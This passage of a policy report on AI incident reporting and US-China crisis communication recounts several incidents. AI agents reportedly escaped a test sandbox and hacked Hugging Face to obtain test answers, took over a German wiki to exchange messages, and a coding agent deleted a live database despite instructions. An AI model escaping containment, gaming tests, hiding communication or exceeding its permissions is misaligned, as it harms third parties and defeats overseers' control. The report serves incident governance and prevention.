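### How current rules miss incidents

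Gomez and colleagues used this exercise to identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection. Their April 2026 version lists three, and another version adds the fourth, which concerns harms that never stop.

The most serious flaw in an emergency is requiring confirmed harm before a report is due. A developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but can't see what happens to them next, and the victims may not know that a stolen model caused the harm. If no report is due until someone connects the theft to the harm, the report will probably arrive after the best time to act.

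Current rules also assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single fake image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, while millions of them would rate 4 or 5. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act specifies how many small incidents add up to a reportable one.

Some thresholds rely on legal terms that nobody can test quickly. To apply the EU clause on fundamental rights, a company would have to know which obligations protect those rights and what counts as a breach of each one. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on real cases.

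Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors such as psychosis or mania. Reporting the same figure every week would be of little use, but a sudden rise would deserve attention. Recognizing a rise requires an agreed normal level, and for now each developer in effect sets its own.

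Better triggers would still miss some incidents. The Russian campaign produced no signal in any AI developer's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore call for making arrangements with such institutions in advance.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause five days later.

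Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had examined the law in July and found the answer less certain. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest to meet, because the damage was so limited.

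In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach and called it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state's emergency office had not considered the breach reportable.

OpenAI probably notified the EU authorities under the Code's broader category of cybersecurity breaches, since the Act's own definition fits the breach poorly. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) also mentions the notice. OpenAI has also sent the Commission a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not give the date of that report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent it promptly.

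Gomez and colleagues did not assess the breach, which happened after they finished their April paper. The following answers independently illustrate how an assessor might have applied their questions on 21 July, using what was public that day.

1. **Cause:** yes, with high confidence, because OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models.
2. **Scope:** yes. This was a civilian company's test.
3. **Immediate escalation:** no, provided that OpenAI could confirm it was able to stop the agents. Nobody had reported weapons advice or stolen weights.
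4. **Pattern:** not yet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts only days later, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts.
5. **Severe harm:** probably not. Financial losses were limited and nobody was injured, although KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data.
6. **Cross-border spread:** no confirmed harm in a second country, and no continuing spread if the agents had stopped.
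7. **Permanent damage:** nobody can take back copied data, but there was no sign of serious consequences abroad.
8. **Near miss:** arguably yes. Agents with these skills might have broken into a hospital instead, and other developers run similar tests.

The outcome is an alert, which could have prompted other developers to check their test environments. A stricter assessor might discard the incident because nothing worse had come close to happening. If OpenAI had been unable to confirm that it could stop the agents, the outcome would have been immediate escalation.

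Later information could also change the result. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing. After the Medicare breach became known in September, an assessor who treated it and the Hugging Face breach as one pattern would have found harm in two countries, which would have been enough to escalate.

### Early triggers and false alarms

Several groups want companies to report before harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues want reports of weapons assistance, stolen weights and loss of control, and GovAI wants reports of near misses. Arnold and Llerena would cover any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. They argue that a law can use a broad trigger if it requires only a short notice, and a narrow one for more demanding disclosures.

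California considered a broader trigger in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or someone stealing its weights. In July 2025, the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the replacement bill, described it as narrower and "light-touch". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now considers the narrower version a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

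OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a suspicion that this would also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for such controls. That is a reason to keep compliance inexpensive, but early reports would be no less useful.

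Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, as well as credible attempts to steal weights. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It might also cover a good deal of routine misbehaviour, depending on how the Commerce Department sets the thresholds.

The main objection to broad triggers, raised by both Thierer and the Frontier Model Forum, is that they produce reports of little use. Gomez and colleagues favour early triggers but acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and make people doubt the process. Arnold and Llerena add that a badly designed reporting duty can discourage testing, because a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment if only the assessment can produce a reportable finding.

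The strength of the objection depends on what happens after a report. A mistaken notice that leads an official to make a phone call wastes an hour or two, but one that leads a government to accuse another could do lasting damage. The threshold for a company to notify its own government should therefore be much lower than the threshold for mobilising several countries.

The risk of flooding an office with reports also depends on the type of incident. If six developers each reported one escaped agent a week, the office would receive about 300 reports a year, which a small staff could read. A duty to report every user in distress could produce hundreds of thousands of reports a week. Early triggers should be limited to a few events that a company can recognise quickly, such as the theft of model weights or an AI system entering an outside computer network without permission. The second trigger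 would have covered both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches without requiring anyone to decide whether the agents had been deceitful. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer without leaving the company's own computers, so California would still need its clause on deception.

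## Shared incident records and investigations

A report of an AI incident can warn people in time to limit the damage, or it can help others avoid the same failure later. A warning has to arrive within hours and needs only a few facts. A report meant to prevent repeats can take months, but it has to explain why the incident happened in enough detail for another company to check its own systems for the same weakness.

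### What the existing collections contain

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes and there was no shared record of them. Its editors work mostly from press reports, and anyone can submit one. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1,828.

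The editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 27 of them under scams and impersonation and 11 under AI agents and cybersecurity. Many came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of AI-made election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that recorded incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but greater press interest could explain part of the rise.

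Public accounts also tend to lack the technical facts an engineer would want. Entry 1,828 describes an incident in late October in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published an account but named no models or developers because it had not verified which were involved. A developer reading the entry can't tell whether its model was responsible.

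The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a collection about ten times larger, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*). It held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from the OECD's mid-September count of about 17,000. Software gathers news articles, and AI writes the summaries and labels. The monitor also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard it listed on 2 December was Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. The collection is useful for following press coverage, but an engineer looking for the cause of a failure would have to search through a lot of commentary.

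Companies have information that journalists don't. Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures or examples. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The sharing is a pilot among the Forum's six members, which include neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

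Three of those members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed similar breakouts by their agents within a short period in the summer of 2026. Either they did not warn each other or the warnings came too late to help, although some of the breakouts may have happened before anyone could have given a warning.

California's annual summaries, due from January 2027, could draw on confidential reports that neither journalists nor competitors have seen. The first summary may contain little, because the state's definition of an incident has excluded most of what AI agents have done so far. Anonymity may also be hard to preserve, because there are so few frontier developers that a description detailed enough to be useful may identify the company.

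*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of 487 records about AI agents, produced by merging duplicates among 602 candidate reports. The records describe which tools each agent had, how freely it could act and what set off the failure. General databases don't consistently require these details.

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This share is not a failure rate, because it depends heavily on who publishes. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of vulnerabilities involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records from real-world attacks or accidents.

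The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They found that 92 of the registry's records describe failures without an attacker, which InjecAgent does not cover. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

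### Turning a report into a lesson

Reports are easier to compare if everyone uses the same form. The OECD's form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 fields, chosen from 88 candidates found in four existing frameworks. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know these details, but it means a developer could complete the compulsory fields without identifying the model that failed. Governments that adopt the form should require developers to provide these details, as the framework allows.

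*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's form with those of the European Commission and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission wants to identify the exact product, CSET asks for technical documents, and the OECD puts more weight on how people were using the system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement on what incident reports are for. Even dates can be ambiguous. The Commission asks when the incident ended, which could mean when the harm stopped or when someone fixed the system.

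Before sharing a report, someone has to remove personal data, trade secrets and details of unfixed weaknesses. Removing names may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. Removing too much makes the report useless, for example if all that remains is that an agent exceeded its permissions. Adding that the agent found a password in a folder the testers had forgotten would show other companies what to look for while revealing almost nothing about the model.

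The next task is to group incidents by cause. A chatbot that leaks medical records and an agent that deletes a database do different kinds of harm, but both may have had more access than they needed. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on harm and others on cause, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none covered the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the database's entries, because human review is becoming impractical. Using models saves time, but they can't supply a cause that the original report left out.

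In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that missing data also weakens the rules that depend on it. If nobody collects information about a type of harm, officials can't rate its severity or set a workable threshold for it. International banking rules offer a precedent, because banks could monitor unusual losses only once they had agreed on categories for them and reported them consistently.

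Investigators can establish causes that press reports miss if they have records of what the agent did, which tools it could use and what its instructions were. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method that looks for causes in the system's training, in its surroundings and in the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request. They add that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information for investigators to trace what happened.

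According to Hoefer, the voluntary US guidance of October 2026 asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also distinguishes "control incidents", in which an agent oversteps its limits without being told to, from cases in which an attacker misled the agent. Often only an investigation can show which happened, so the first label should be provisional.

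An investigation helps other companies only if someone tells them what to change. The OECD's framework gives no guidance on preventing or correcting failures, and EU rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn.

McGregor hoped companies and governments would contribute to a common pool of incident data, but after eight years this has not happened as planned. McGregor blames liability for much of the companies' reluctance. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents privately and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. This would make each company's products safer but would leave its competitors to discover the same problems themselves.

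### GovAI's proposals

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious AI incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. Its main example is the Hugging Face breach, for which EU rules did not require an outside investigation. A voluntary investigation produced concrete lessons, but its scope was limited and it left important questions unanswered.

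GovAI recommends seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to those responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
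7. Require companies to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

Preserving data should come first because it can't wait until after a crisis. A government can appoint an investigator a month late, but the investigator can do little if the company has deleted its logs. Storage costs money, and logs may contain users' private conversations, so a retention rule should specify what to keep and for how long. Better tracing would help in cases like Epoch's, where the victim could not confirm whose models were involved.

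Independent investigation is the most expensive of the seven. It needs people who understand the models, have no stake in the result and can demand access to a company's records. A government could still choose those people and settle the terms of access before an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about near misses, which it would generally leave to voluntary sharing. A duty to report would burden its members, but a government could keep that duty narrow and set up a confidential voluntary scheme for the rest. Aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind.

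### The aviation precedent

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the FAA also has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes of its own, for groups such as pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers.

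Aviation also separates learning from punishment. International rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, as Gomez and colleagues note. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to the separation of airlines, regulators and independent investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board. Without that separation, it argues, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add both protection from liability and independent investigators to the EU's AI reporting rules.

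NASA has collected two million voluntary reports of aviation problems, but Kumar and colleagues note that the agency warns against using them to estimate the total frequency of such problems. An AI incident record could likewise be useful without measuring how common incidents are.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on technology. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault that one finds may affect all the others. AI companies train their own models, keep their methods private and replace a model within months, so a lesson about one model's behavior may soon be out of date. But many of the failures in 2026 involved the models' surroundings, such as test environments from which a model could reach the internet. Lessons from these failures apply to other companies and remain useful when the model changes.

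Airlines also have a common interest in public trust, since a crash can make people afraid to fly with any of them. AI companies share some of that interest. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible. That may not persuade a company to share an account of a failure if its rivals could learn from it how the company trains and tests models.

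Much of aviation's reporting also comes from individuals. AI reporting laws rely mostly on a few companies, whose lawyers can review the reports in full. Engineers and outside testers often see the problem first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A confidential channel for those people would be cheap to set up. NIST, which does not punish companies, would be a better host for it than the White House task force.

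### A record shared between rival states

Secrecy is a harder problem between governments. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short, undated and unsigned proposal, would have the two governments report serious incidents to each other within 48 hours, through existing secure points of contact. An incident would qualify if an AI system caused death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and developers from both countries would review the reports together.

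The proposal lists five items for each report. Some are much safer to share than others.

| Item | What it could reveal | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The abilities of an unreleased model | The published card, or only the type of system |
| Nature of the failure | A way to attack or misuse the model | The weakness in the model's surroundings, after repair |
| Containment status | Very little | Whether the system has stopped, and who confirmed it |
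| Impact summary | Which national networks are fragile | The sector and rough scale of the damage |
| Follow-up measures | Details of defences | The change other developers should make |

The 48-hour deadline is a poor fit for both purposes of a report. If an agent is inside a foreign power grid, the affected country needs a warning sooner than that, but finding out why the agent got there takes longer. Governments should send the containment status at once and the rest of the report after an investigation.

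The financial threshold is also too low. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database describes a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used AI voice-changing software and took at least $28 million. If fraud counts, ordinary crime could take up much of the two governments' time. The proposal would also exclude near misses, which can offer the same lessons without the damage. Joint review by developers would have competitors reviewing one another's failures. Government testing institutes would be better reviewers, and the proposal already gives them a coordinating role.

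Some Chinese institutions are interested in this kind of sharing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, written mainly by researchers in Beijing with contributors from several countries, calls for coordinated incident reporting so that one organisation's findings can protect others elsewhere. It found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed. The report does not represent any government's position and excludes military AI.

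A useful entry could be as short as a note that an agent under test reached the internet through a software-update service, that the developer has closed the route, and that others should check for the same gap. American developers would need to check before their government sent the entry to China, because the entry would also show hackers where to look. A Chinese laboratory could then inspect its own test environment without relying on the American account.

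## How crisis lines between states work and how they have performed

Officials dealing with a foreign AI agent in their power grid need answers immediately, while a shared record can wait until the incident is over. A crisis line lets officials question the other government directly, as long as someone there answers.

### The parts of a crisis line

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a text link rather than the red telephone shown in films, because its designers feared that live interpretation would cause mistakes and heated exchanges. Under the United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government wrote in its own language. The Soviet Union therefore sent Washington four sets of Russian-language telegraph equipment and received four English-language sets in return, each with a year's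 supply of spare parts. Both ends had encoding machines, and the two governments exchanged the key tapes through their embassies.

A crisis line also needs people on duty. In 1988 the American end of the Washington–Moscow hotline, at the Pentagon, had two people on each eight-hour shift, one to look after the equipment and an officer fluent in Russian to translate. If a message suggested imminent disaster, they telephoned the gist to the White House before finishing the translation. Having the recipient translate preserves the sender's exact words, but the translator must understand the subject. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing US–China lines lack people with the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is.

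A duty officer can pass a message on, but someone with authority has to decide how to reply. The 1963 memorandum requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require a reply.

An agreed message template saves time and makes a hurried official less likely to omit something important. According to a *Washington Post* column cited by VOA, American officials used a template designed for crises when they wrote to Moscow about election hacking in 2016. It also helps to agree in advance on when to use the line, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear accidents in 1971.

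Operators check that the line still works by sending regular test messages. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual every even hour, and the Soviets sent Chekhov every odd hour. The Americans avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia. The tests were useful because the cable could be damaged, as when a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut it by accident. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement … To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) also gave the operators a separate channel for resolving technical problems before they sent a leader's message.

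None of this is expensive. The harder choice is who should be at each end.

### Leaders, armed forces and specialists

A leaders' line connects heads of government, who can commit their countries. But a call between them is a political event, and their advisers will want to discuss it first.

Military lines connect defence ministers, commanders or units in the field. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) cites press reports that American and Russian air operations centres used their line as often as ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. India and China have at least six lines along their disputed border, which let local commanders talk as soon as a minor clash begins.

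Technical lines connect specialists. The United States and China have one for space, which an American operations centre can use to warn its Chinese counterpart that two satellites are about to collide. According to *China*, an interview with the Carnegie Endowment scholar Tong Zhao (Mishra, 2024), these warnings bypass the foreign ministry and the embassies. Messages on the leaders' line go first to a telecommunications office in the Chinese leadership's compound. That office also receives messages on the defence lines and decides which military body should get them.

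### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons by ordinary telegraph. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one 3,000-word letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the time it had drafted a reply, a second, tougher letter had arrived, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions.

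Officials had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States submitted a proposal in December, the Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. This was fast for Cold War diplomacy, but the first test message still came ten months after the crisis.

The best-documented use of the Washington–Moscow hotline was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, because the American government has declassified the messages. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages. Johnson assured Kosygin that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel and arrange a ceasefire. Kosygin complained that events did not match these assurances, and on 10 June he threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. Johnson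 responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria. The fighting ended soon afterwards, partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted.

Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment, but other historians think the same exchange helped prevent a clash. Both readings are plausible because a threat raises tension, but the other side also learns from it where the limit is while there is still time to respect it.

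American leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a message over it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter described his protest at the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 as the toughest message of his presidency. The line's speed also caused a problem in 1967, when the leaders overlooked the results of an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

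Accidents are the closest match to an AI incident, but there is little evidence of how hotlines perform in them. The Soviet Union is said to have used the hotline in December 1984 to warn that a stray missile was heading towards Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland. The story seems to come from a British tabloid, and little else supports it. In March 2022 India launched a missile into Pakistan by mistake. The two countries had a hotline for such an event but reportedly did not use it.

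### The record between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and a military line, the Defence Telephone Link, in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing in a crisis.

| Year | Event | What American officials tried | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
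| 1999 | US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin | No answer for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the ship | Acknowledged, then ignored |
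| 2020 | China feared a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley called on the military line | Call taken |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and General Milley tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary called on the military line | Call refused |

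Several of the cases on this list, which commentators often cite as proof that China ignores hotlines, did not clearly involve one. For the 2001 case, Karson and Koh describe unanswered calls on the leaders' line, whereas Freeman and McFarland describe an ambassador telephoning a ministry. According to Geographical, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, later wrote that she got through by having Argentine officials carry a phone to her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue. In 2016 the military line seems to have stayed unused. In 2022 China cancelled several related military talks in protest at Pelosi's visit, but did not formally suspend the line. Only the 2020 and 2023 cases clearly involve a call on the military line, and China took one of those calls and refused the other.

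The successful call shows how a line can be used to reassure the other side. American officials knew what to say partly because people in unofficial talks between the two countries had passed on the Chinese military's real fear of a surprise attack. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." No attack came, though there is no way to know what China would have done without the call.

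A call may be slow to arrange even when the recipient is willing to talk. Karson and Koh report that the military line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes four stages: one side asks for a call, the other agrees, officials schedule it, and the two sides talk. It also lists a 48-hour response window for the leaders' line, and names the brigade and battalion lines on the Indian border as the only Chinese lines without one.

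In an AI incident, that delay would add to the time the company takes to report. If a developer took the full 72 hours New York allows, the two governments would not talk until at least five days after it recognised the incident, even if its report reached Washington immediately.

China has nonetheless kept agreeing to new arrangements, often soon after a crisis. Talks on the leaders' line followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. Two agreements on military encounters followed a dispute over hacking in 2014. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced more military channels. Freeman and McFarland infer that China values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, and they say the US should not mistake this for a willingness to talk during the next crisis.

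### Why Beijing does not answer

One explanation is that the officials who receive the call are not authorised to answer it. Freeman and McFarland write that officials below the top leadership have little power to decide, and risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. They wait until the leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. China's defence minister also has less authority than an American defence secretary. Dong Jun, the minister in 2024, did not sit on the commission that commands the armed forces. Messages are also routed through the leadership's compound, which fits this explanation.

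But centralised authority explains delay better than refusal. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said it had declined the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, so someone had evidently decided not to take it.

The second explanation is that Chinese leaders do not want to make American military activity near China safer. On this view, if a phone call can settle every collision, the United States will send more surveillance flights and sail closer to islands that China claims. Freeman and McFarland's title compares a hotline to a seatbelt that encourages a driver to speed. Public statements support this explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that in 2021, when Washington was seeking talks, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman replied that it should not ask for a hotline while building up its forces in the region.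 Fortune (2023) describes a Chinese suspicion that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. However, an official statement may be a bargaining position, and the Carnegie Endowment found Chinese scholars divided on the value of military contacts.

A state can also leave a call unanswered to send a message. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University whom the Jamestown Foundation quotes, writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve. China's behaviour towards its neighbours is consistent with this. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam during a period of good relations, but did not answer calls from the Philippines when relations between the two countries were bad. It suspended its line with Taiwan in 2016, a year after opening it, when a president less interested in unification took office in Taiwan.

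The Jamestown Foundation suggests that an unanswered call means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. This fits 2020, when they feared an attack and took the call. But relying on this interpretation would be reckless, because the caller can't distinguish deliberate silence from indecision among the leaders or an absent operator.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is authority, a text line would help, because officials could consult before replying. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's suggestion that the line let a junior official acknowledge a message without committing the government to an answer. If Beijing objects to the US activity itself, new equipment won't change that, but a line that covers only accidents might give less offence. If Beijing is using silence to send a signal, no design will prevent it,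 and Washington needs other ways to reach Beijing.

Nor is the problem only Chinese. Russian commanders declined calls from their American counterparts in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Lines for cyber incidents

The victim of a cyber incident, like the victim of an AI incident, often can't tell whether anyone ordered it. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three communication links that the United States and Russia agreed on in June 2013 to deal with this problem.

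- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Officials would send formal questions about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices at the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry that the two sides had created in 1987 and staffed around the clock.
- The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a secure voice line to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

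This division of work is sensible. Engineers handle routine data, duty officers handle formal enquiries, and senior officials step in if the first two links fail. The arrangement was also cheap because the second and third links used existing systems.

The risk reduction centres faced a test in 2016, when Russian intelligence was interfering in the American presidential election. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, Washington used them to send Moscow a message. Press reports called the channel the "red phone", but *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling* (McClure, 2016) notes that it was separate from the leaders' hotline. According to NBC Philadelphia, part of the message warned that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it.

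The link worked in the sense that Russia replied. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages, four from each side, and only three of the eight had any substance. The United States raised the scanning of state election systems in its first message and supplied technical details in a later one. Russia denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

After the election, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", CyberScoop reported. Little of this can be credited to the hotline message. President Obama had already confronted Vladimir Putin in person in September, and the US government had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. Four days before the vote, NBC reported that American hackers had broken into Russian power and telecommunications systems, in what looked like a deliberate leak.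 Any of these could have reduced the activity, or Russia may have finished what it wanted to do, since the release of stolen emails had by then gone on for months.

American officials gave somewhat different reasons for using the link. One told the press that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging". Susan Rice, then national security adviser, told the Senate committee that using it was not meant to escalate matters and answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington did not use official channels. The link was meant for clearing up misunderstandings, but the United States used it to deliver a warning about something it did not consider a misunderstanding.

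The exchange also shows that the victim learns little from a denial, because a government can deny an attack whether or not it ordered it. The same limit would apply to AI. The technical details are more useful because an innocent government can use them to find the source on its own territory and shut it down, and the victim can then observe the shutdown.

The United States and China agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015 and set it up the following year. Neither Miller nor Freeman and McFarland record any use of it, so its effect is unknown.

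### Which lines get answered

The lines with the best record of use connect people well below the top leadership, each deal with one practical problem, and carry routine traffic. The Syrian and Indian border lines fit this description, as does the line between North and South Korea, which the two sides use every day for ordinary business. When an urgent message arrives on such a line, the people at both ends already know the procedure and probably each other.

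The content of the call also seems to matter. China answered in 2020, when it was frightened and the caller offered reassurance, but not in 1999 or 2023, when it saw the caller as the offender. An American warning that an escaped AI agent was inside a Chinese network would partly resemble both cases, because it would contain information China urgently needed and an admission that an American company was to blame.

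These cases are weak evidence about what makes a crisis line work. Perhaps a dozen are well documented, and governments keep most crisis messages secret. The features also tend to occur together, so it is impossible to tell whether the Syrian line worked because it was low-level, because it was narrow, or because neither air force wanted a collision. Good relations may lead governments both to answer the phone and to settle their disputes peacefully. Routine use also does not guarantee that a line will be open when it is most needed, since North and South Korea have cut theirs in periods of tension.

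Crisis games could provide better evidence. Researchers could give half the teams a working line and the other half none, or compare a line that requires 48 hours' notice with one that allows an immediate acknowledgement. Players know that no real war will follow, so the results would not show for certain how leaders behave. But a game with about a hundred participants would cost only tens of thousands of dollars, and governments could run one before choosing a design.

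## The US-China AI incident channel

When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, researchers had already been designing one for more than two years. Their designs contain much more detail than either government has announced.

### Proposed designs

In June 2024, Ruhl made an early case for a channel. The United States and China could open a dedicated AI line or, more simply, agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing leaders' and military lines. Either version would cover military and civilian systems. In Ruhl's military example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China that anything the drone does next is unintended. In the civilian example, an advanced system trained by a laboratory in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to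 get into critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

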